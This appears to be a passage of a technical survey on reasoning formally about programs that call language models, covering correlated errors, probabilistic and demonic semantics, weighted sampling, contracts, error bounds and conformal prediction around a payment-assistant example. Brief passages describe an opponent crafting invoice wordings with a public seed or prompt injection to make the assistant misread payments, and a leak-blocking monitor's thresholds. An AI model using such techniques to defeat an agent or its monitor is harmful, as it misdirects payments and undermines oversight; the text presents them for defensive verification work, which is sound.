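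Switching to another model helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

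### State that providers document

Noninterference for LLMbda requires that a response depend only on the current conversation. Anthropic's release notes from the summer of 2026 describe several kinds of state outside it:

| Documented feature | How it could affect a later call |
|---|---|
| Prompt caching: the service reuses work on text it has already processed, at a lower price | The price can reveal that an earlier prompt began the same way |
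| Memory stores that an agent can read and change | Text from one session can appear in another |
| Spending limits on agent sessions | A session pauses because of what it has already spent |
| A check on edited conversation histories for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | The same request can fail on a new account and succeed on an old one |
| Mandatory 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | None, unless something feeds the stored text back to a model |

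The developer chooses whether to attach a memory store, and can give it a label like any other data. Caching is less visible. It is meant to save computation without changing the answer, but Qin and colleagues found that it can change the logits. In standard vLLM, processing a prompt from scratch and reusing a cached beginning gave the same logits in only 3 of 14 comparisons. The differences are rounding noise and would rarely change a token, but they mean that one conversation can affect the logits in another even if the model has no memory feature.

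The calling program can also cause the difference. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that an agent's memory, search results and list of tools all go into the text the model receives. Two calls that look the same to the user may therefore have different prompts, and fixing the seed cannot remove that difference. A log of the exact prompts would reveal it.

Documentation describes what a provider intends, and it can change at any time. A customer can test for hidden memory by mentioning a random number in one conversation and asking for it in the next. If the number comes back, the service has memory, but a failed test doesn't rule memory out, because the service may store the number and use it only in response to a question nobody has tried.

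| Idealisation | Evidence | Can engineering enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prompts get equal responses | 80 different answers to one prompt at temperature zero (Thinking Machines Lab) | Yes, for a fixed model, configuration and seed, if one controls the server |
| The response distribution stays the same over time | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints (Chauvin and colleagues) | Yes on one's own server; customers of a hosted model can only look for changes |
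| Repeated calls are independent for a given prompt | Expected from random sampling, but shared load or a hidden answer cache can break it | Yes, with a fresh seed for each call to a deterministic engine |
| Errors are independent across a set of tasks | The same wrong answer at least nine times in ten on 16% of questions (Pinhanez and colleagues) | No, because some tasks are harder than others |
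| Nothing carries over between conversations | Documented memory and spending limits (Anthropic); changed logits after cache reuse (Qin and colleagues) | Yes on one's own server, by clearing all state; outside tests can refute it but not confirm it |

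## Probabilistic semantics: proofs that assume a response distribution

Developers who run their own server can keep a model's response distribution fixed and draw each response independently. Given such a distribution, a semantics can assign a probability to every result of the calling program. Claim D, that the assistant makes the right payment with probability at least 0.95, can then be checked by calculation.

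### Programs as functions on distributions

In 1981, Kozen showed how to do this calculation one construct at a time. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020), in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, explain the method for a small language with tests, loops and coin tosses. An ordinary semantics turns one memory into another. Kozen's semantics turns a probability distribution over memories into another distribution, so one calculation follows all runs at once. With a model call in place of the coin toss, the rules are:

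```
x := call(p)          divide the probability of each memory among the possible responses
P; Q                  apply P, then Q
if b then P else Q    apply P where b is true and Q where b is false, and add the results
while b do P          add up the probability that leaves the loop after 0, 1, 2, ... rounds
```

The rule for loops omits the probability of runs that never leave the loop. A program's result, or *denotation*, is therefore a subdistribution, whose total probability can be less than 1. The difference from 1 is the probability that the program never ends. A loop that can never exit has the denotation zero.

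A loop that tosses a fair coin until it shows heads ends within k rounds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This approaches one as k grows, so the loop ends with probability one even though an endless run of tails is possible. An unlimited retry loop around a model call also ends with probability one if each attempt has an independent chance of passing the check. But if the model gives the same rejected response every time for 6% of invoices, the probability that the loop ends is only 0.94.

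A program can end with probability one and still take infinitely many steps on average. Dahlqvist and colleagues give the example of a random walk on a square grid that stops when it returns to its starting point.

In principle, the model supplies the response probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) uses this to define a distribution over the programs a model may write and over the results of running them. For claim D, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the right payment, and the right payment can't be determined from token probabilities.

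### The payment assistant with two attempts

Suppose a single call leads to the right payment with probability 0.90, a wrong payment that passes the check with probability 0.04, and a rejected reply with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that the call never returns. The assistant makes at most two independent attempts.

| | Right payment | Wrong payment | Rejected | No result |
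|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second attempt, which divides the rejected 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Whole program | 0.945 | 0.042 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |

The denotation assigns probability 0.945 to the right payment, 0.042 to a wrong one and 0.0025 to the message "No payment made". These add up to 0.9895. Claim D is false, because 0.945 is below 0.95. Someone who examined only the runs that finished would conclude that the claim is true, since 0.945 / 0.9895 is about 0.955.

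More retries would not help, because even with unlimited attempts the probability of the right payment is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947. A time limit does help if the program treats a call that takes too long as a rejected reply. The probability of rejection then becomes 0.06, and two attempts give 0.90 × 1.06 = 0.954.

### Random choice and unknown choice

This calculation uses the same figures for every invoice. If an opponent writes the invoice, the figures depend on what they write, and there may be no probability to assign to that choice. Kozen's semantics has only random choice. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) describes pGCL, a small language that also has choices without probabilities.

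Their calculus works backwards from the end of the program. It starts with a function, *post*, that assigns a number to each final state. For claim D, *post* is 1 if the program made the right payment and 0 otherwise. Then wp(P, *post*) is the average value of *post* that P guarantees, whatever the unknown choices turn out to be. If *post* is always 0 or 1, this average is a guaranteed probability, which for claim D is the probability that the program makes the right payment.

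```
wp(x := E, post)               =  post with E in place of x
wp(P; Q, post)                 =  wp(P, wp(Q, post))
wp(if b then P else Q, post)   =  wp(P, post) if b is true, otherwise wp(Q, post)
wp(P [prob. p] Q, post)        =  p × wp(P, post) + (1 − p) × wp(Q, post)
wp(P [unknown] Q, post)        =  the smaller of wp(P, post) and wp(Q, post)
wp(abort, post)                =  0
```

Unknown choice is called *demonic* because the calculation assumes the worst case. In a program without random choices, wp is 1 if the program is certain to achieve its goal and 0 otherwise. The calculus therefore includes the any-response reading. If the model call is a demonic choice among all strings and every call returns, claim A has the value 1 and claim D has the value 0.

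The two kinds of choice can also describe partial knowledge. McIver and Morgan's "capricious coin" shows each side with probability at least 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 is unspecified. Similarly, a developer may know only that a model is right with probability at least 0.90. The other 0.10 is then an unknown choice. In the worst case it always produces a wrong payment that passes the check, so the guaranteed probability of a correct payment stays at 0.90 however often the program retries. Proving that retries help also requires an upper bound on the probability of errors that the check misses.

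### An opponent who chooses the invoice

Suppose invoices come in two layouts. One shows a single total, and the other shows a net and a gross amount, which the model finds harder to read. With a time limit on calls, the figures might be:

| Layout | Share of mail | Right | Wrong but acceptable | Rejected | Right after two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single total | 80% | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.9785 |
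| Net and gross | 20% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.826 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.948 |

The averages for a single call are still 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, but two attempts now succeed with probability 0.948 instead of 0.954, and claim D is false again. The probability is lower because most of the rejected replies concern the harder layout, where a retry is less likely to succeed.

Now suppose an approved supplier, who would gain from a misreading, chooses the layout. Let r be the probability of a right reply for that layout and j the probability of a rejected one. Working backwards gives

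```
second attempt alone:               r
both attempts:                      r + j × r
choice of layout, then attempts:    min( 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.95,  0.70 + 0.18 × 0.70 )  =  0.826
```

The assistant now makes the right payment with probability at least 0.826, regardless of the shares of mail. If the supplier always uses the harder layout, the probability is exactly 0.826. Unlimited retries would raise the bound only to 0.70 / 0.82, or about 0.854.

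A real opponent can write any text, so the minimum would have to be taken over every possible email. Nobody has figures for all of them, and a successful prompt injection could bring the minimum close to zero. A programmer can restrict the inputs, for instance by accepting only electronic invoices with a fixed set of fields. The proof then needs a figure that holds for every such invoice, so an average over past mail is not enough.

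The bound still holds if the supplier's choice is narrowed, for example by a contract that prescribes one layout. McIver and Morgan define refinement, the step from a vaguer program to a more definite one, so that it preserves such bounds. The same step can make secrecy claims false, a problem known as the refinement paradox.

An upper bound on the probability of a wrong payment requires the largest value that probability can take. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) defines an *angelic* version of the calculus alongside the demonic one, which takes the larger value at each unknown choice. The two versions agree when a program has no unknown choices. Here a wrong payment has probability 0.02 × 1.03 = 0.0206 for the first layout and 0.12 × 1.18 = 0.1416 for the second, so the angelic value is 0.1416.

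The calculus answers one such question at a time, and the worst layout may differ from question to question. The guaranteed probabilities of a right payment, a wrong payment and no payment are 0.826, 0.0206 and 0.0009, which add up to only 0.8475. Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024), in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, present a logic that can describe whole distributions. One statement in this logic could cover both layouts, with & for the unknown choice:

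```
(right 0.9785, wrong 0.0206, none 0.0009)   &   (right 0.826, wrong 0.1416, none 0.0324)
```

The supplier may also pick the layout at random, so a program's meaning has to include every mixture of these two distributions. Zilberstein and colleagues also need the mixtures because Varacca and Winskel had shown that without them there is no suitable way to compute the meaning of "P, then Q" from the meanings of P and Q.

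### When the opponent chooses last

The supplier had to choose a layout before the model drew its response. McIver and Morgan use two coins to show how much this order matters. The first coin shows heads with probability p, an opponent sets the second, and the goal is for the coins to match.

```
random coin first:     p × min(1, 0) + (1 − p) × min(0, 1)   =   0
opponent first:        min( p, 1 − p )
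```

An opponent who goes last sees how the random coin landed and sets the other coin to the opposite side, so the two never match. If the opponent must go first, the best choice is the side the random coin is less likely to land on, and with a fair coin the two match with probability exactly 1/2.

Zilberstein and colleagues express the difference as a distributive law, under which choosing after a random event is the same as choosing a complete plan beforehand. A plan for the coin names a side for each result, so there are four plans. An opponent who chooses before the flip can use only the two that name the same side for both results.

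This order can change in a real system if a deterministic engine uses a fixed, public seed. If the supplier can run the same model with the same seed and prompt, they can try many wordings of an invoice and send one that the assistant will misread or reject. If each of 100 wordings of the easier layout leads to the right payment with probability 0.9785, and the results are independent, then all 100 do so with probability 0.9785¹⁰⁰, or about 0.11. The guarantee therefore falls from 0.9785 to about 0.11, although the response distribution for each wording is unchanged.

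The average of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the averages, so the opponent never does worse by going last. To get the better bound, the program should draw a fresh seed after the email arrives and keep the seed secret.

### Answers fixed in advance

For LLMbda, Garby and colleagues connect a semantics of distributions, which describes all runs together, to an interpreter that carries out one run at a time. The interpreter is a deterministic function that takes a program, a limit on the number of steps and a table o. The entry o(i, c) is the answer to call number i if the conversation at that point is c.

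Now draw each entry o(i, c) independently from M(c), the model's distribution after conversation c. The interpreter theorem is the precise form of the equivalence between a random model and a random choice among fixed ones:

```
⟦program⟧(result)   =   the probability that, with a random table,
                        the interpreter returns this result for some step limit
```

The missing probability on the left corresponds to tables with which the program gets stuck or needs more steps than any limit allows.

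For the assistant with two attempts, suppose each attempt starts a new conversation, so both calls have the same conversation c. The program makes the right payment if the table meets one of these conditions:

```
o(0, c) is right                               0.90
o(0, c) is rejected and o(1, c) is right       0.06 × 0.90
```

Together they have probability 0.954, as before. Because the table includes the call number, a run reads each entry at most once. The interpreter can therefore draw each entry when it needs it and get the same distribution of results as if it had drawn the whole table first.

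The theorem assumes that the entries are independent, so it doesn't cover a service that stores an answer and returns it again. It also assumes that the conversation c alone determines the distribution of a response, whatever the call number, which excludes a model that the provider replaces halfway through a run. Finally, the response probabilities must add up to one, which excludes a call that never returns. A failed request is still allowed because the interpreter turns it into an error text that counts as a response.

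In a live run, a function that contacts the model service replaces the table. Lean treats this function as one fixed but unknown table, so a theorem about every table applies to the live run directly. A theorem about probabilities applies only if the service's answers follow the assumed distribution, which Lean can't check.

The idea of fixing answers in advance comes from Burton's *Nondeterminism with Referential Transparency in Functional Programming Languages* (1988). In a purely functional language, an expression always has the same value, which seems to leave no room for outcomes that can vary, such as which of two messages arrives first. Burton gave the program an infinite tree of undecided choices as an argument. According to HaskellWiki's *Burton-style nondeterminism*, each node holds one decision and two subtrees, which the program can pass to its different parts. The computer settles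 a decision when the program first uses it, and after that the decision "will never change".

Dahlqvist and colleagues use a list of random numbers instead of a tree. Each request takes the next number, so the order of requests affects the result. If the next two numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, `rand() / rand()` gives 0.4 when evaluated from left to right and 2.5 from right to left. Both orders still give the same distribution of results. Similarly, reordering two independent model calls can break a test that replays recorded answers, even though it doesn't change any probabilities.

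### PPDL and weighted runs

A program can also use probabilities to choose among several of its own runs. Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, present a language for programs with several model and tool calls. Each model call draws a sample. A further statement, `factor`, adds a number to the run's score, and a run with score s has weight eˢ. A factor of log 0.5 halves the weight of a run, and a factor of −∞ removes the run. The program's result is a distribution over return values, the *posterior*:

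```
P(v)   =   total weight of the runs that return v  /  total weight of all runs
```

The exact definition takes the limit of infinitely many runs, while the implementation makes a small number, called *particles*. *Importance sampling* applies the formula to these particles. If every run has the same weight, the formula gives a majority vote. *Sequential Monte Carlo* pauses the runs at each factor, replaces low-weight runs with copies of higher-weight ones, and continues. Users can switch between these methods without changing the program. Laurent and Platzer also separate a program from the search through its possible runs, but their search trees do not define a distribution over results.

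Mandel and colleagues' example asks a model for a Python function that computes centred hexagonal numbers (1, 7, 19 and so on). The prompt states that the tenth is 271. The program first asks for a plan in English and then for the code. One factor comes from the same model, which judges whether the plan is correct. Its weight is

```
P("true") / ( P("true") + P("false") )
```

where the probabilities are those of the judge's next token. The other factor depends on the warnings of flake8, a tool that looks for mistakes and poor style in Python code. Five runs gave this result:

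| Function returned | Runs | Posterior probability | Value for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3n(n + 1) | 3 | 0.00005 | 331 |
| 1 + 3n(n − 1) | 1 | 0.99988 | 271 |
| 1 + 6(n(n + 1)) / 2 | 1 | 0.00007 | 331 |

The weights select the second function, which is correct, while a majority vote would wrongly return the first. The third function is equivalent to the first but written differently, so four of the five runs made the same mistake.

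The judge was useful here, but the program could have rejected those four runs without it. The prompt contained a test that neither factor ran. A factor of −∞ for any function that doesn't return 271 for n = 10 would have removed all four, however the judge rated their plans.

### What the posterior measures

It is tempting to read 0.99988 as the probability that the function is correct. The semantics gives it a narrower meaning, the share of the total weight that belongs to runs returning this function. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability a and one particular wrong answer otherwise, and a judge assigns them the weights s and t. With infinitely many runs, the posterior probability of the right answer is

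```
a × s / ( a × s + (1 − a) × t )
```

With a = 0.9, s = 0.9 and t = 0.1, this is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. That figure is justified if the judge's errors are independent of the model's. If the judge is the same model and repeats its first answer, it adds no evidence, and the confidence should stay at 0.9. If the judge favors wrong answers, with s = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the posterior falls to 0.5, although the model alone is right nine times out of ten.

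Dividing by the total weight also hides how poor all the runs were. If the best of five wrong answers has weight 10⁻⁶ and the others have 10⁻¹⁰, the best gets a posterior probability of 0.9996. Kozen's semantics would leave the probability removed by a failed test visibly missing from the total. A PPDL user can detect this problem by checking the average weight before the division. Reweighting also can't produce an answer that no run has returned. If the model gives the right answer once in 20 runs, five runs will all miss it 77% of the time.

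Mandel and colleagues show a second set of runs step by step. In these runs, the judge gave one plan a probability of almost one, even though the printed extract of that plan contains the formula 3n(n + 1) + 1, which is wrong for this numbering. The model then wrote correct code anyway. In other runs, plans with an equivalent formula got weights below one in a million, so the judge's score didn't depend on the formula alone.

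Mandel and colleagues tested PPDL with six open-weight models from 2025 on five benchmarks, using five particles. The table below shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five runs was right.

| Model and benchmark | Single run | Majority vote | Importance sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo | Right answer among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
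| granite4-small, school mathematics (GSM8k) | 83.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| granite4-small, basic Python tasks (MBPP) | 69.7 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, competition programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 40.2 |

Weights helped in many of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But in the last row, importance sampling did much worse than a single run, even though at least one of the five runs was right on 40.2% of the problems. The majority vote also did worse than a single run, so the scores can't be the only cause. Failed runs may often return the same text, such as an empty program, while correct programs differ in wording and split the vote. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that steering by factors is only as good as the information in them, and plan to calibrate the scores.

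Their last experiment used scores more safely. An agent searched for proofs of 244 mathematical statements, and the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked each attempt. Sequential Monte Carlo used the number of errors in a failed proof to decide which runs to continue, but the agent stopped only when Rocq accepted a proof. With the same budget of a million tokens, a single run that kept repairing its attempt proved about 73 statements, 40 independent runs proved 88, and 40 runs with sequential Monte Carlo proved 95. A misleading score can waste tokens, but it can't make Rocq accept an invalid proof.

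## Contracts and error bounds: where assumed reliability figures come from

The calculations for claim D used assumed figures, such as a 0.90 probability that a single reply is right. A program with many steps needs a figure for each step and a way to combine them. Developers often organise this work with *contracts*, which state what each step needs and delivers.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

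A contract has an *assumption* about a component's surroundings and a *guarantee* about what the component does when the assumption holds. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can exceed the correct one without breaking its contract.

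For a single step of a program, the usual notation is Hoare's {P} step {Q}, which means that if P holds before the step, then Q holds after it. A payment workflow could have these two contracts:

```
{ the email is a genuine invoice }        extract   { payee and amount match the invoice }
{ payee and amount match the invoice }    pay       { the warranted payment has gone out }
```

Each guarantee implies the next assumption, so if the email is genuine and both steps meet their contracts, the workflow makes the right payment. A programmer can prove the contract for `pay` from its code and the bank's specification, but has to assume the contract for `extract` because it describes the model's behavior.

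### Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks agent workflows in this way. A workflow is a graph of steps with instructions in English. A language model translates each instruction into preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step requires. In one of the paper's examples, a step stores evidence as snippets with a text and a source. The next step requires passages with a quote and a page number, plus a summary that no step writes. Lean reports the mismatch before the workflow runs.

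The check relies on an assumption called LLMExec, which the Lean library states as an axiom. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
axiom llmExecAxiom (node) (env) (h : node.precond env) :
    ∃ env', node.postcond env env'
```

According to this axiom, if a step's precondition holds, there is some state in which its postcondition holds. But the model might never reach that state, so a model that misreads every invoice satisfies the axiom as long as a right answer exists. A useful contract would require the postcondition to hold in every state where the step can end.

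The axiom is also inconsistent, because it covers every definable node, including one whose postcondition no state can satisfy. For that node, the axiom implies that such a state exists, and Lean can then prove any statement. Restricting the axiom to postconditions that some state satisfies would remove the contradiction, but the axiom would then add nothing. The useful part of the system is that it compares what a step requires with what earlier steps should provide, and this doesn't need the axiom.

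Wang and colleagues tested whether this comparison finds real faults. For each of two tasks, they picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, and ran them with five models:

| Task | Solved by workflows that passed | Solved by workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points (10.00 to 19.60) |
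| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points (5.66 to 13.07) |

With so few workflows, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. A repair experiment gives better evidence. The check had flagged one programming workflow whose steps couldn't see the earlier conversation. When Wang and colleagues let the steps see it and changed nothing else, the share of problems GPT-5.2 solved rose from 52% to 62%.

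They also reviewed by hand the 1,460 conditions that a model had written for these workflows and found 36 errors. Correcting these errors changed none of the verdicts. But even the workflows that passed the check failed on more than 40% of the programming problems, so someone still has to measure how reliable the steps are.

### A contract layer with a measured success rate

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that checks contracts while the program runs. ("DbC" stands for design by contract.) The programmer writes the preconditions and postconditions of a model call as ordinary functions. When a check fails, the layer sends the error message to the model and tries again, up to a limit. The estimated success probability is the share of N runs in which every check passed.

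If the last attempt also fails, the program continues with either a safe default or the model's raw output. If the payment assistant uses the raw output, claim A is no longer certain unless the program checks the payment again before calling `pay`.

To simplify reporting, Leoveanu-Condrei groups the checks into families and multiplies their success rates, but acknowledges that the families may depend on each other. If two families each pass in 90% of runs, the product is 81%, but both could pass in anywhere from 80% to 90% of runs. Counting the runs in which both pass avoids assuming independence.

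### Twenty steps in a row

*A program logic for union bounds* (2016) adds a failure probability β to each contract. If P holds before the step, Q fails to hold afterwards with probability at most β. When one step follows another, their failure probabilities add up:

```
{P} c₁ {Q}  with failure at most β₁        {Q} c₂ {R}  with failure at most β₂
------------------------------------------------------------------------------
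                {P} c₁; c₂ {R}  with failure at most β₁ + β₂
```

This rule uses the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. It needs no independence. Twenty steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 therefore all succeed with probability at least 0.80. The exact figure depends on how the failures coincide:

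| Failures of the twenty steps | Probability that all steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 0.80 |
| Independent | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 |
| Always in the same runs | 0.99 |

Assuming independence makes little difference here. It matters more for 200 steps, where the product is 0.134 but the union bound falls to zero and gives no information.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that the product is a valid lower bound, even without full independence, if each step fails at most 1% of the time among runs in which all earlier steps succeeded. A contract meets this condition if its 1% bound applies to every state that satisfies the precondition. A 1% failure rate averaged over all runs may not meet it, and then only the 0.80 figure is safe.

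Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose separate contracts for a plan's intent, its environment and its physical execution. They offer several ways to combine the three success probabilities. One of these adds the probabilities that two layers fail together:

```
P(safe)  ≥  p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail)
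```

This formula is wrong. Suppose all three layers rely on the same model and fail in the same 10% of runs. The system is then safe with probability 0.9, but the formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 1.0. Li shows that with three or more steps, a correction of this kind gives an upper bound on safety instead of a lower one. A valid version adds only the overlaps along a tree that connects the steps. For three layers, this means adding two of the three overlaps, which gives the correct result, 2.7 − 2 + 0.2 = 0.9.

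### Retries

Failures that tend to coincide raise a program's chance of success when every step has to succeed, but lower it when one success is enough, as with retries. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the program always recognises success, the probability that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

Now suppose that the model always fails on 5% of inputs and the average for one attempt is still 0.9. On the other inputs, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947. Three attempts succeed with probability

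```
0.95 × (1 − 0.0526³)  ≈  0.950
```

More attempts can't raise the reliability above 0.95. Without an assumption about how failures on repeated attempts are related, we can guarantee only 0.9, because the model might fail on the same inputs every time. Tests have found that deployed models repeat the same wrong answer to some questions, so 0.999 is often too optimistic.

A program's check for success can also be wrong. If a program retries until an imperfect check accepts an answer, the probability that the answer is right follows the same formula as the posterior in PPDL, with the check's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers as the weights. If a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 99% of the time when half of all attempts are right, but only 9% of the time on a hard task where one attempt in a thousand is right. An answer that passes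 only after hundreds of attempts probably belongs to a hard task, so it deserves less trust than one that passes at once. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in answers that human experts re-evaluated, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found it in programming tasks with weak tests.

Running the checker several times and taking a majority vote can make the final answer less likely to be right. In a calculation from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) where 40% of single attempts are right, the final answer is right with probability at most 0.561 with one check, but only 0.500 with very many. The probability falls because a wrong answer that the checker accepts 60% of the time will almost always win a large majority vote.

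A retry can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 540 of 1,319 answers. Of those flagged, 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying all 540 corrected 58 wrong answers but made 50 right ones wrong, a net gain of only 8.

### Votes over a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how well this arithmetic can work. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate model call proposes each move, and the program repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree, the chance of getting s steps right is

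```
( p^k / ( p^k + (1 − p)^k ) )^s
```

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, taking one vote per step would almost certainly produce an error somewhere in the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the probability of completing the whole puzzle without an error to 0.35, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 0.999. Meyerson and colleagues estimated p on a sample of steps, chose a lead of three (k = 3), and completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

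The votes weren't fully independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were also both wrong on many steps until the program discarded long and badly formatted replies, whereas with independent votes this should have happened on one or two steps at most. If the model were more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one on even one step, more votes would make that error more certain, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would miss a single such step 99% of the time. The puzzle was also a favourable case, since every prompt contained the correct strategy.

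*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also relies on votes. It justifies treating them as independent by using different random seeds and temperatures, but these don't stop a model from repeating an error on a misleading prompt.

### The worst case by linear programming

A developer may know how often each component fails but not how the failures are related. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute the highest risk consistent with this knowledge. They assume a range for the probability of each uncertain fact, and rules for how each command passes on sensitive data.

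In their example, an agent redacts a.txt, merges the result with b.txt and sends it to an outsider. File a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9 and b.txt with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The message leaks data if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and redaction fails. Three facts can be true or false in eight combinations, and the probabilities of these combinations are the unknowns of a *linear program*:

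```
maximise     the total probability of the combinations that leak
subject to   combinations in which a.txt is sensitive add up to 0.9
             combinations in which b.txt is sensitive add up to 0.2
             combinations in which redaction fails add up to 0.1
             all eight add up to 1, and none is negative
```

The maximum is 0.30. This distribution reaches it:

| Probability | a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Leak |
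|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.1 | no | no | no | no |

If the facts were independent, the risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272, and a monitor that blocks at 0.30 would let the message through. The difference can be much larger when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If each run fails with probability 0.1, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.01 that both fail, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

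The exact program doubles in size with every additional fact. For use during a run, Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a *semidefinite program*, which tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact maximum. On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, it blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98.3% of the runs it blocked were over the limit. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

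A simulation that assumed independence and picked a random value from each probability range caught only 60% to 70% of the risky runs on one of these benchmarks. When it used the upper end of each range instead, it caught 83% to 96%, so the independence assumption explains only some of the misses. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When the files were positively correlated and the limit was strict, up to 39% of the simulation's blocks were unnecessary.

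These tests don't measure how many real leaks the method prevents. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the input probabilities at random, judged every method against the exact linear program, and left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules. They also assume that attackers can't influence how often a tool fails. On long runs that merge many files, the bound can rise to 1.0, and the monitor then blocks everything.

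### How many tests a figure needs

To get the failure rate of a tool, Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest running it on N examples with known answers and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives an upper limit u at a chosen confidence level. If no test fails and the confidence level is 95%, u solves

```
(1 − u)^N  =  0.05
```

A developer therefore needs 299 tests without a failure to support a figure of 0.99. With twenty different steps, all the limits must hold at once, so each may be wrong with probability only 0.0025. Concluding that the workflow succeeds with probability at least 0.80 then takes 597 tests without a failure per step, or 11,940 in total. Testing the whole workflow supports the same conclusion after 14 runs without a failure.

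In all 12 configurations of a two-step security system, Li likewise found that testing the whole chain gave a tighter bound than combining separate figures for each step. Separate figures are still useful when the steps come from different suppliers or when many workflows share a step. They also let a developer replace one step without testing the others again. But if every step calls the same model, updating that model makes all the figures out of date, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge.

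The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that their inputs come from the same distribution as real inputs. Twenty steps from a single agent run don't count as twenty independent tests, because each step depends on the conversation so far.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee for a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose the payment assistant has 99 old invoices with known amounts. For each one, the developer records a score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right amount. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new invoice, the program keeps every candidate amount whose score is no higher than the threshold.

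This set contains the right amount with probability at least 0.9 if the old and new invoices are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 invoices is equally likely. The new invoice's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9. This guarantee holds for any model and any score, though a bad model produces larger sets.

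A program could pay automatically when the set contains one amount and ask a person otherwise. But the 0.9 is an average over all invoices. If half of them produce a single amount and all the errors fall in that half, 20% of the automatic payments are wrong.

The guarantee also covers only one step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that applying the method separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. By the union bound, a run of twenty steps has a total error of at most 0.10 if each step has an error of at most 0.005, but the sets then become larger and the program asks for help more often. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between models, notes that the program must fix the number of rounds in advance and that free text would need an extra step to produce a list of candidate answers.

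### Opponents and models that recognise tests

An opponent who chooses the inputs breaks exchangeability, because the new invoice is no longer like the old ones. Ordinary use can break it too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users adapt to earlier responses and that model updates can change the response distribution.

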